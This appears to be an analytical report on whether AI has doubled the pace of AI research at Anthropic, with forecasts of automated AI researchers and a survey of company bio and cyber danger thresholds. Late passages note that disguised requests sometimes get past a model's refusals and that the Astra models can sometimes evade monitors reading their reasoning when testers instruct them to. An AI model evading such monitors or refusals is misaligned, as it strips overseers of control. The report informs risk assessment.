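Cotra also assumes that ideas get harder to find. The disagreement is over whether AI adds research labour fast enough to outpace that difficulty. Paul Christiano, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, points out that the roughly doubled pace already includes the effects of diminishing returns and limited computing power. So those effects haven't prevented a first speed-up. But METR's finding supplies only the 12 in the series, and nobody has yet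 observed the 6.

Anthropic's staff reported twice the productivity gain from the company's best internal model that they had reported from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Under Cotra's formula, doubling the labour would raise research speed by about 40%. That is substantial, but it wouldn't cut the next stage from 12 months to 6, even if ideas got no harder to find.

### Whether the gains reach other fields

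An AI could be superhuman at AI research and mediocre at everything else. Patel expects its discoveries to improve AI at other tasks too, because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Developers likewise first built reasoning models for school mathematics and simple coding problems. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. He grants that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize Problem but can't edit his videos, but it is still far better than GPT-3 at basically everything.

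Models also need data, and good data might require experts in each field whom an automated AI researcher couldn't replace. To test this, Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared the text collections and model designs that developers used between 2019 and 2026. Data explained more of the progress in pre-training than design did. The collections had improved mainly because people found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. But the study covers only pre-training. The skills that agents lack may depend more on later training, where a company has to create realistic practice for particular jobs.

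Thompson says a model can practise coding millions of times in a few days because coding happens entirely on a computer. It can't practise running a factory or negotiating a treaty that way. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo expects current limitations, such as models needing far more data than people need, to "melt away relatively quickly" once research speeds up, leaving AI that learns fast from all sorts of experience. If he is right, the AI could learn a job by doing it for a short time, as a new employee does. But automated researchers would first have to work out how to build such AI, which human researchers have not done, and nobody knows how hard that will be.

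Even if AI were expert in every field, people would still have to put it to use. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote talk by a Princeton researcher, takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

### When the AI Futures Project expects a SAR

In its update of 10 November, the AI Futures Project estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways. It started from METR's findings, which it converts into an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7, meaning that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. The dates come from Lifland and colleagues:

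| Method | Date for a SAR | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress continues, with no further speed-up from automation |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Uplift grows exponentially, and staff estimate it accurately |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | AI keeps taking over research tasks at the recent rate |
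| Extend the uplift gained per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Each point adds more uplift than the last, by a steadily growing factor |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can drive an explosion |
| The AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 | The model's structure and METR's estimate are both right |

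The method based on research taste assumes that taste rises as models improve, and estimates when it will reach the level a SAR needs. Accounting for uncertainty in the method's parameters shifts the estimated date by two months. The method leaves out any further speed-up, so Lifland and colleagues see its result as evidence that a SAR could arrive in 2027 even if progress doesn't compound. This conclusion holds only if taste keeps improving along with the things developers can measure.

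Extrapolating the uplift that staff report gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think this date may be too late, because the assumed exponential growth ignores the extra speed that automation would bring. But they also think staff may be overestimating how much AI helps them, which would make the date too early.

Anthropic's automation levels come from a graph the company shared of the percentage of its research and development tasks that AI does to various degrees. Extending the trend assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones. If companies automate easy work first, the last tasks will need the most judgement, and the trend will slow before AI can do everything.

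The estimate based on Epoch's index depends on how much AI was already helping a year ago. If staff reports are accurate, the estimate is December 2027. If AI was giving no meaningful help a year ago, all of today's uplift has appeared since then, and the estimate moves up to July 2027.

The full AI Futures Model includes the feedback from automation and simulates many futures under different assumptions, such as how fast taste improves and how much labour adds to research. For the November forecast, the team kept only the futures in which AI-attributable acceleration reached 1.7 in November 2026, and took the median date for a SAR among them. When the team also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because growth in the remaining futures was slower than it typically was in those that matched November alone.

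Filtering like this is reasonable if the model is basically sound, but even under Kokotajlo's August assumptions, the team's most aggressive, fewer than 4% of simulated futures had an acceleration that large by November. In the median future that passed the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with agents that can't tell when they have solved a problem. The model may have produced the right acceleration for the wrong reason, in which case its date of February 2027 deserves little weight. Lifland and colleagues could not draw strong conclusions about why their model had been wrong.

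The other methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but most of them rely on the same information about Anthropic, so one error could shift several dates at once. Mowshowitz puts the odds of a SAR in 2027 at a little less than even, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development down.

### Christiano's and Erdil's expectations

Paul Christiano expects even more AI progress over the next year than most of these methods imply. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique behind ChatGPT, and led safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which reprints lectures he gave in November, he expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research the way it has automated mathematics.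 On Patel's podcast, he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about a third if companies don't slow down.

He changed his mind because of how well AI now does on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and because of recent evidence from Anthropic and METR about Anthropic's rate of progress. Christiano's figure refers to AI much better than people at almost everything, a higher bar than a SAR. It also leaves a two-thirds chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year. He says in the lectures that no quantitative model supports figures of this kind, and that any number is a subjective opinion.

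Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much less convinced that AI research will speed itself up. In the debate with Kokotajlo that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil traced most of their disagreement to the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a company has fixed computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data. Better AI uses them more efficiently to make still better AI, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it slows to a stop. The company might then make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for this and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Patel writes in his summary that Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

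Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The gap between that date and 2029 shows how much his forecast depends on the feedback loop. If better software can't drive progress alone, companies presumably have to wait for more chips and more real-world data. Even so, 2040 is much earlier than Erdil used to expect. In 2025, Patel titled the opening part of an interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu "AGI will take another 3 decades".

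Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online game store Steam and control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that a large acceleration would probably follow. He puts the chance of an explosion within three years above 50%.

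They agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and moderate disagreement about each of the four premises could put two people on opposite sides of the question. Suppose one person gives each premise an 85% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, and another gives each 65%. Multiplying the four together gives the first person a 52% chance of an explosion and the second 18%. These figures are close to the positions of Kokotajlo and Erdil, though neither worked out his forecast this way.

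## Whether AI has already doubled the pace of AI progress

Most forecasts for a SAR rely on one finding, that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's safety framework also sets a threshold at a doubled pace of progress. Whether the company has crossed it depends on how one measures progress, how much of the speedup AI caused, and whether one counts models available only inside the company.

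### How Anthropic and OpenAI define the threshold

The threshold belongs to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic calls it "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra restates the policy, the company reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
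- The automation of AI research plausibly explains this, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The company can meet this threshold by expecting a doubled pace without having measured one, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. But the wording also makes the threshold harder to reach, because the comparison is with the fastest earlier period, not the average one, and it covers capabilities overall, not just the ones that are easy to test.

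In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, both based on what a model could do. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher level if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The 2026 version, as Cotra describes it, concerns the pace of a whole company's progress, which depends on several models, the staff who use them and the chips they run on. This makes it harder to say which model reached the threshold.

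The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would conclude this if an agent outperformed human research scientists, or if a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, took a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasted for several months.

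In an internal OpenAI poll on almost exactly what the High level requires, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest model to a mid-career engineer. The speed test for the Critical level requires a fivefold acceleration, which is much stricter than Anthropic's threshold. If OpenAI had doubled its pace, as Anthropic seems to have done, it would still be far below that level.

### What METR found at Anthropic

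METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes their report at length, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become, figures for headcount and computing power, surveys, and counts of the code that staff had written. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which left out some particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

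The main published result uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed its index to put models on a single scale even if they have taken different tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and *a* sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Fitting this formula to many scores at once gives a capability figure for each model. Plotting those figures against time shows how fast a company's models are improving.

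On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez reports that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, different sets of benchmarks and certain models left out, and that almost every version still showed a speedup of about 2 times.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because it also allows for the chance that the index misses something important. For example, the estimate of 1.9 assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, and collecting more data from the same index would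 not test that assumption.

METR's team still disagrees considerably, according to its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the project accept the doubling. METR finds such an acceleration surprising, given diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its conclusions and to disclose that they depended on the removed material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable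 concern, but the public now has to trust METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, because researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it into one picture.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain.

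Of the possible causes of the acceleration, METR is most confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez says a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. The timing is also consistent with AI speeding up AI progress, because the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

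The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, though. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration started in late 2025. According to The Indian Express, METR found that AI's contribution grew over the following year. So it may be partly a coincidence that the acceleration started when AI became useful for programming, and the case for 80% depends mainly on what has happened since. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about that.

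New training methods can speed up progress without automated research. In April, Epoch AI attributed the industry-wide acceleration it had found to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. But METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, well after reasoning models appeared, so the old rate already includes some of their effect. That makes it hard to attribute Anthropic's further acceleration to them.

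Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish. By August it did about a quarter, under human supervision. That share alone would not double the pace. If AI did a quarter of the work and people did the rest at their old speed, they would finish about 1.33 times as fast (1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33). Most of the speedup would have to come from AI helping people with the other three-quarters, which is what Anthropic's staff told METR. One researcher said people find promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

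The 80% figure makes a difference to whether AI has doubled anything. Multiplying the extra progress by AI's share gives the AI-attributable acceleration:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

This matches the figure that the AI Futures Project uses in its forecasts. If METR's estimates are right, Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. Applying the same share to the ends of the confidence interval gives an AI-attributable acceleration of between 1.4 and 2.4.

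### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra's estimate that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive starts from the share of progress that comes from algorithms. Suppose a company used to make 10 units of progress a year, 5 from additional computing power and 5 from better algorithms. To make 20 units with computing power still supplying 5, it needs 15 from algorithms, or three times as many as before. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the original 10, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. In general, if *a* is the share that algorithms used to supply,

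speed-up needed in algorithms = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / *a*

Squaring the result then gives the labour required in her model. The table applies the same steps to other estimates of the overall speed-up, on the assumption that AI causes all of it.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up needed in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.5–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
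| 1.7 (the part METR attributes to AI) | 2.1–2.4 | 4.2–5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5–3 | 6.3–9 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 4–5 | 16–25 |

Cotra's final figure of 10 is slightly above the range for a doubling because it also allows for easy ideas running out.

The required labour uplift is very sensitive to the overall speed-up. An error of 0.3 in METR's estimate of the speed-up, which is small compared with its stated uncertainty, would change the required uplift by the equivalent of several times the workforce. But even at the low end of METR's range, if AI is causing the speed-up, it must be making researchers more than twice as productive.

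*My picture of the present in AI* works in the other direction and estimates that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast make overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The effect is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms supply perhaps 60–80% of progress. Shares in that range would slightly lower Cotra's figures. Doubling overall progress would then require algorithms to improve 2.25 to 2.7 times as fast, and a labour uplift of about 5 to 7.

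### What staff and their code can show

METR considered the Anthropic staff's reports of a 12-fold gain very weak evidence, according to Infobae, though they seem to support Cotra's figure. The reports came from informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff put little effort into answering, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Some people may have been thinking only of the tasks they give to AI. If AI makes half of someone's job 12 times as fast and doesn't help with the other half, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold uplift would mean AI helped Anthropic as much as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and while thinking. It considers this very unlikely for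 the models Anthropic had then.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in a May review of the company's February risk report. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claims about automated research, and objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

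People have misjudged whether AI speeds up or slows down their work. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of a 2025 METR trial. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

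The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how useful AI is today, but the programmers' misjudgement is still relevant. They thought they were 1.25 times as fast when they were really 0.84 times as fast, overstating their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overstate theirs by the same factor, their estimate of 12 times falls to 8, which is still in the range that produces a doubling in Cotra's model. But there is no particular reason to expect the error to stay the same size. Someone who supervises many agents at once has to imagine doing work that they would probably never have attempted alone, which seems harder to judge than whether one task went faster.

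The agreement between 10 and 12 also depends on when staff answered. METR's figure covers the whole year from October 2025, but with Mythos 5, a few months before October 2026, staff reported only about half as large a gain, and earlier models helped them less. If Cotra's formula is right, AI was therefore too weak for much of the year to have doubled the pace by itself. This fits METR's view that other causes mattered more at the beginning, and suggests that AI's full effect would show up only in the most recent models.

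Counts of code give a more objective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day as they used to. The company warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone would have more than doubled what a researcher gets done under all the standard economic models he tried, but others at METR disagree.

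A simplified calculation shows how much the result depends on that assumption. If code counts for 40% of research output in a formula like Cotra's, eight times as much code gives 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3 times as much research. If half of the new code is padding, useful code has grown only fourfold, which gives about 1.7 times as much research. Kwa's estimate is a minimum and leaves out AI's help with everything except coding, so it is consistent with Cotra's 10 but can't confirm a figure that high.

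### Whether Anthropic's models really improved twice as fast

Toby Ord interprets Anthropic's test scores differently. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After adjusting for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the latest year. If 5 of those points came from one unusually large training run that won't soon be repeated, the underlying rate is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. For Ord's reading to hold, a little over half of the extra progress must therefore have come from such a one-time jump.

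This doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster. A company's computing power can grow steadily while the company uses it unevenly, for example by training several modest models and then one very large one. Over a few years the jumps would average out, but METR had only one year of faster progress to measure.

The models that came after Mythos are the best public test of whether it was a single jump, with growth close to the old rate before and after. If it was, the estimated rate should have fallen as later models extended the period. Instead, it rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added Anthropic's new unreleased models. This weakens Ord's argument but doesn't refute it, because those models might also have come from unusually large training runs, and the two estimates differ by much less than the uncertainty in either.

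Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores are the main evidence Anthropic let METR publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, so its researchers probably have more than one reason for believing their conclusion. But the redacted evidence can't persuade someone who wants to check the reasoning, and anyone who has to rely on the published data should give a figure like 1.4 serious weight.

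Anthropic might also have been catching up. Its acceleration looks smaller when METR compares its models with other companies' models instead of with its own earlier ones. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have already shown to work, but only until it catches up. METR says rivals may instead have tuned their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic look further behind than it was. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

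Catching up matters particularly for Anthropic's threshold, which measures acceleration against the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. METR lists reasons to think Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If a fair baseline were 20% higher than the one METR used, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.6 times.

The objection that I find METR's evidence least able to answer is that the index consists mostly of tasks that are easy to grade.

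METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, but Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capabilities. If progress on messier work has sped up less, the overall pace could still be well short of double. For example, OpenAI's agents have improved more slowly on real research tasks than we would expect from METR's time horizons.

METR replies that the index has sometimes understated progress. AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This shows that the index can miss large advances, but it only partly answers the objection. Proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check, and the index could still overstate progress in work that is harder to check, such as deciding which experiment to run.

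METR also says the pace could be higher than its estimate, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and Anthropic is still handing more of its research to AI.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's statements changed quickly in the second half of 2026, partly because newer models kept changing the estimate.

| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
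| August | Anthropic's risk report | Progress has sped up "by less than a factor of 2" |
| September | Technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| By early November | Technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times as fast |
| Early November | Anthropic's updated share filing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | 1.9 times as fast, including unreleased models |
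| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already |
| Later | A further share filing, according to Rodriguez | Anthropic has crossed the threshold |

METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. That is less than 2, so the August statement was literally correct, but the difference over a year amounts to only 11 days of progress at the old rate. The confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so the data cannot show whether the company's acceleration is above or below 2.

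The August report may also have assessed something slightly different from the threshold. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said it did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. By METR's estimates, that was still true in October, when AI was speeding up research by a factor of about 1.7. The threshold, as Cotra restates it, compares the total pace with an earlier period and requires only that AI plausibly explain the change. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold even if its statement about AI's own effect was still correct. The company had also become less confident in its August assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

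UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch story, says the early November filing warned about future models crossing the threshold. It adds that Anthropic had not identified any current model as over the threshold and was still evaluating the data. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, read the same policy alongside METR's findings and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

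Cotra's reading fits the wording better. The policy counts a doubled pace that the company expects as well as one it has observed, so if Anthropic expects its next models to double the pace, it can treat the threshold as met before they arrive. The strongest argument on the other side is that METR measured a doubling only on well-specified tasks, and against a baseline that may have been unusually low. A company could reasonably say that it had not yet observed a doubling in the pace of overall capabilities progress, but it would be harder to say that it didn't expect one.

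Rodriguez reports that Anthropic resolved the question in a later filing, stating that it has crossed the threshold based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. If so, the company now agrees with Cotra. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has not said how it will respond, only that it is evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

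Anthropic admits in its filing that it has not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately, and that it may not recognise one in time in future. Late recognition is likely when a threshold is defined by a rate of progress, because the company needs scores from several models to tell a new trend from one unusually good model. METR estimates that the faster pace began about a year before Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that the threshold was close. If the pace keeps rising, much more progress will happen during a delay of the same length.

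Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep going. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan Anthropic presented to investors, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. But UA.News reports that Anthropic does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new generations of models safely without meaningful human oversight, and is considering a policy change that would keep people in control of that work.

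## Danger thresholds in company policies and in law

Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace of research applies to a whole company's progress, while most other thresholds in safety frameworks concern a particular way a single model could help someone kill many people or break into important computer systems. Companies have developed these thresholds furthest for biology and cybersecurity.

### How a danger threshold works

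To set a danger threshold, a company starts with a threat scenario. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends writing down who the attacker is, which weaknesses they exploit, what stages the attack goes through and how much damage it does. The company then looks for the stage at which the attacker would probably fail without AI. If attackers usually fail for lack of expert advice, the dangerous ability is giving expert-level advice.

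The company also needs a test for this ability. Evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use substitutes such as exam questions, harmless laboratory work or attacks on a simulated network. Finally, the company decides which safeguards a model with this ability needs. It might filter dangerous conversations and check who is using the model. It might also tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the filters.

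Anthropic calls these "if-then" commitments. Companies often apply the safeguards once their tests can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, even if the tests don't show that the model has it. A model that fails an easy substitute test almost certainly lacks the ability, but one that passes may or may not have it, because answering exam questions is easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an earlier "alert threshold", meant to warn the company that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

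OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Nuclear weapons are on a separate list for further research and have no High or Critical threshold. Requiring dangers to be measurable is practical, but it means that a serious danger gets no threshold if nobody knows how to test for it.

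### The biology and cyber definitions

The table paraphrases the definitions in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework, and the April 2026 framework that covers Google DeepMind's models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, lower level | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | "High": gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats | "Tracked": helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
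| Biological and chemical weapons, higher level | Can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon | "Critical": lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process using connected equipment and no human help | "Critical": helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks, lower level | None listed | "High": removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | None |
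| Cyberattacks, higher level | None listed | "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | "Critical": helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

The same word can mean different things at different companies. Google's "Critical" level for weapons concerns attackers with modest resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's "High" than to OpenAI's "Critical". Google also defines its levels by expected harm, so it has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do, as well as what the model can do.

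The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. An older baseline makes a threshold easier to reach, because the comparison includes all the help AI has added since then. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's threshold even if it is no more dangerous than models already on sale.

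Anthropic commits to the same minimum protections at both of its weapons thresholds, but applies them to more uses of the model at the higher one. These protections include filters, access controls and payments to people who find ways around the filters. OpenAI's framework is stricter as written, because if a model reaches a Critical level, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

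A company can also act without a threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a large increase in its hacking ability, although the company lists no threshold for cyberattacks.

### Which models have crossed which line

| Model | Threshold | Company's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Treated as reached |
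| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic, novel weapons | Not reached |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, High for cyber | Reached |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI, Critical for cyber | Reached |

The judgement on Opus 5.5 comes from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2 in November. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the company's assessment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that its tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. Testing is difficult partly because the threshold concerns AI that can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. Few people could judge whether a model's design for a novel weapon would work, and building it to find out would be unsafe.

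OpenAI went from its first High rating for cyber to its first Critical one in about seven months. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

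On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with extra restrictions on advanced cybersecurity work.

The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did. But OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a public release in only 27 days, and it wrote the standard itself and also decided that it had met it. A 2025 post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had criticised the framework for committing the company to little and for leaving its response to Critical models unsettled. The company later worked out much of that response while developing its first Critical model.

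The safeguards are also incomplete. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting past the model's own refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). OpenAI has other protections, such as filters and monitors that read the model's reasoning. But its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to.

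### The British test of the Critical rating

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it.

AISI published the results on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The gap between these two models and Sol is far too large to be luck, but a dozen runs can't show that a model is completely reliable. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

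According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, the institute thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results fit the second part of OpenAI's definition well, because the models received only a goal and devised new methods to reach it. They fit the words "end-to-end" less well, because a setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, so they skipped breaking in from outside.

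Other conditions also favoured the models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small, had no cloud services, and had automated defences but no human defenders. But the institute thinks the models can probably do more than they showed, and better tools or human guidance could have improved their results.

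Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a more mixed picture. Irregular, an outside evaluator, tested models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, about twice Sol's rate or more at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" well-defended critical systems or a new kind of end-to-end attack on well-defended targets, so how far Astra meets it depends on what counts as well defended. I think the rating is reasonable, mainly because a company deciding on safeguards should not wait until a model passes the hardest test.

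### Whether crossing a line predicts harm

The best experiment on biology so far found that AI assistance had little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

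So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Novices with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range that included both a slight disadvantage and more than a doubling.

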